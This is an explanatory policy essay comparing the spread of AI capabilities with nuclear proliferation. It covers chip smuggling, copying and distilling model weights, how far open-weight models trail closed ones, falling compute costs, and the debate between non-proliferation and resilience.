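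But chips are smuggled on a far larger scale than fissile material. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. All the weapons-usable nuclear material in known trafficking cases would total less than one significant quantity. A developer can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, whereas a bomb-maker has to physically possess the uranium.

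Controls on chips also weaken over time. A bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium, as it did in 1945, but better methods and hardware keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI capability. A stock of smuggled chips that is too small for a dangerous capability today may be large enough in two years.

Electricity is a weaker barrier. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its cooling, a data centre with 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts, and one large power reactor could supply eight such centres. A site that size is hard to hide, but it looks much the same from outside whether its owner is training a dangerous model or serving customers.

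Skilled people are also scarce, but companies can't stop them from leaving. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now has one of the world's best models.

### What it takes to copy a model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 3 trillion weights. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model is harder, because the weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. That would take at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes each. Buying them would cost several hundred thousand dollars, but a user could rent them by the hour.

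A state must make more fissile material to build a second bomb, but someone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing and needs more chips only to run both copies at once. Chips therefore limit how much a new holder can do with a model more than they limit who can have it. Because weights are so easy to copy, they are more like the bomb plans on the Khan network's computers than like uranium, although the plans are useless without fissile material and weights need only chips that anyone can rent.

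### How capabilities spread

Rivals can develop the same capability independently. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so perfect security at either company would not have kept the discovery to one company.

Published research makes rediscovery easier. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods. The leading open-weight developers share less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with full details of its training data. Without those details, outsiders can run and adapt a model but can't easily rebuild it.

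A company can also train its own model to imitate a stronger one by sending the stronger model a huge number of questions and training on the answers, which researchers call distillation. In a joint report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) write that major Chinese developers did this to American models through fraudulent accounts. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a White House official said in July 2026 that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for distillation. The two committees think much of China's apparent progress depends on such copying, but this is hard to verify because the same companies also do a lot of their own research.

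Outsiders can distill a model only if they can query it. A developer can prevent this by keeping the model in-house, but then earns no revenue from selling access.

Developers sometimes give their weights away. An open-weight release reaches everyone at once, and the developer can't take it back.

Theft is the route most like nuclear espionage, although someone who steals a model gets a finished product instead of a design. IAEA inspectors can detect a theft of nuclear material by checking how much is left, but this kind of check would not reveal a stolen model because the developer would still have the original.

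### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay between closed and open-weight models. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score. The delay grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

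Earlier releases show no steady trend. The delay was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, while Mozilla compares the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

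| Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, best American open-weight model, on the same day (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

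The private benchmarks probably measure the real gap best, because the questions in public ones can end up in a model's training data. All these figures count from the day a closed model became available, but developers may have had the same capability in-house for months before that, as Raschka notes. If they had it three months earlier, the private-benchmark delay would be 11 to 13 months.

Capabilities also become available on cheaper machines. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

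### A withheld capability, five months later

Hacking is the clearest example of a capability that a developer tried to withhold. Early in 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. According to the House committees, an American developer reported five months later that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own at a comparable level. The committees add that a user could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

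Zhipu was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The restrictions may have slowed Zhipu down, but they did not keep it more than a few months behind in hacking.

To avoid giving attackers similar help, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and practice tasks before releasing the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous version had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because hacking draws on the general programming skills that Moonshot wanted to keep.

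Filtering training data is a partial barrier at best. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, and another developer may not filter its data at all. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that push AI's hacking abilities past their current limit, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). That aim still allows Moonshot to release weights that match the hacking abilities of models already available.

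China's government could do more than Moonshot did. In October 2026, it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that find security flaws automatically. The House committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Chinese companies had released no weights, the best open-weight model in December would have been Amazon's, and the delay would have been about six months instead of three.

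### The same file for customer service and hacking

The House committees were mainly worried about American dependence on Chinese models. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Airbnb and DoorDash both use them, though neither has paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks it would need six months to replace one built into a larger system (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026).

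Ordinary adoption is much harder to separate from the spread of dangerous capabilities with AI than with nuclear technology. A country can buy reactor fuel without getting anything it could use in a bomb. But when a company like Airbnb downloads an open-weight model to answer customers, it gets the same weights as a criminal who wants the model for hacking. Demand from such companies gives developers a reason to keep releasing weights, although Airbnb's own use does not make an attack more likely.

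The committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open-weight models as a replacement. These measures would not make open-weight models scarce. They could reduce dependence on China while giving attackers more models to choose from.

### From $1 billion to $10 million

A capability also spreads as it gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

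Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to use at first, perhaps because it takes a vast number of AI agents working for months. It has to become 100 times cheaper to cost $10 million. If the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, the time this takes is:

Years = ln(100) ÷ ln(*f*)

At 13-fold a year, the answer is 1.8 years, or about 22 months. Other rates give very different answers.

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Years to reach $10 million |
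|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, when a capability is new | 1.1 |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 1.8 |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, two years later | 3.0 |
| 2.1-fold | Zhu's price index | 6.3 |

The last row comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which adjusted the posted prices of more than 3,000 models for quality. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models produce much more text as they reason. If that continued, the example would never reach $10 million. Zhu's index is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data changes it by two-thirds of the estimated fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the price decline that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

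All these rates describe the cost of running a model. Training a model to a given level of capability also gets cheaper, but probably more slowly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halve the computing needed about every eight months. At that rate, the cost of a $1 billion training run would fall to $10 million in about four and a half years, or sooner if chips also got cheaper.

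Once a developer releases an open-weight model with the dangerous capability, others no longer have to pay to train it, only to run it. Keeping such models closed would therefore slow the spread more than making training slightly more expensive. A chip shortage would also help by raising the price of computing. Some projects also need laboratories, materials or practical skill, which don't get cheaper at the same rate as AI.

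### Keeping AI scarce or preparing for its spread

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a non-proliferation policy for AI. Governments would treat advanced chips somewhat like fissile material, tracking where they are and stopping smugglers. Developers would protect their weights from theft and build safeguards into their models. The policy is mainly meant to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. For rival states, the paper relies more on deterrence, with each state expected to threaten sabotage if another tries to dominate through AI.

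Narayanan and Kapoor think non-proliferation would fail because the knowledge is already widespread, states can easily afford the training, and criminals can ignore licences. As costs fall, governments would have to watch more and more data centres. They also think non-proliferation would leave society fragile. If everyone relied on a few models, one flaw could expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a closely held model leaked, a government that had counted on secrecy would have few other defences ready.

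Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage when dangerous capabilities spread. Governments would set up early-warning systems, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition and open releases, though more cautiously, because they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever existed.

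The delays support their claim that controls leak. But a control that fails after a year can still be useful if defenders spend that year fixing software or improving the screening of dangerous materials. Resilience takes time to build, and non-proliferation is one way to gain that time. The two policies conflict most directly over open-weight releases, which give defenders better tools but shorten the time they have to prepare.

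### A moving frontier and a fixed danger

The number of developers at the frontier can stay small while the number of people with access to a particular capability grows. If one company's model first became able to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen in January 2027, and open-weight models were eight months behind, anyone could download that capability in September. By then the company may have a much stronger model and still be alone at the frontier, but it would no longer control the capability it had in January.

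Whether a model's lead over others or its absolute capability matters more depends on the danger. A company or government that used AI to seize power would need an advantage over everyone who might resist, so the main risk would stay with whoever had the best models. AI help with a pathogen becomes dangerous once a model reaches a fixed level of capability, even if better models exist elsewhere. Those better models offer protection only if people use them to build defences.

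Hacking falls in between, because defenders can use the strongest models to find and repair flaws before attackers with weaker models discover them. How much this helps depends on how quickly the repairs reach people. Raschka made his comparison in response to the cryptography announcements in early December 2026. Suppose the unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were three months ahead of public models, and open-weight models are another four to ten months behind. Someone using an open-weight model might then find the same weaknesses between July 2027 and January 2028, and anyone still relying on the affected cryptography would be exposed.
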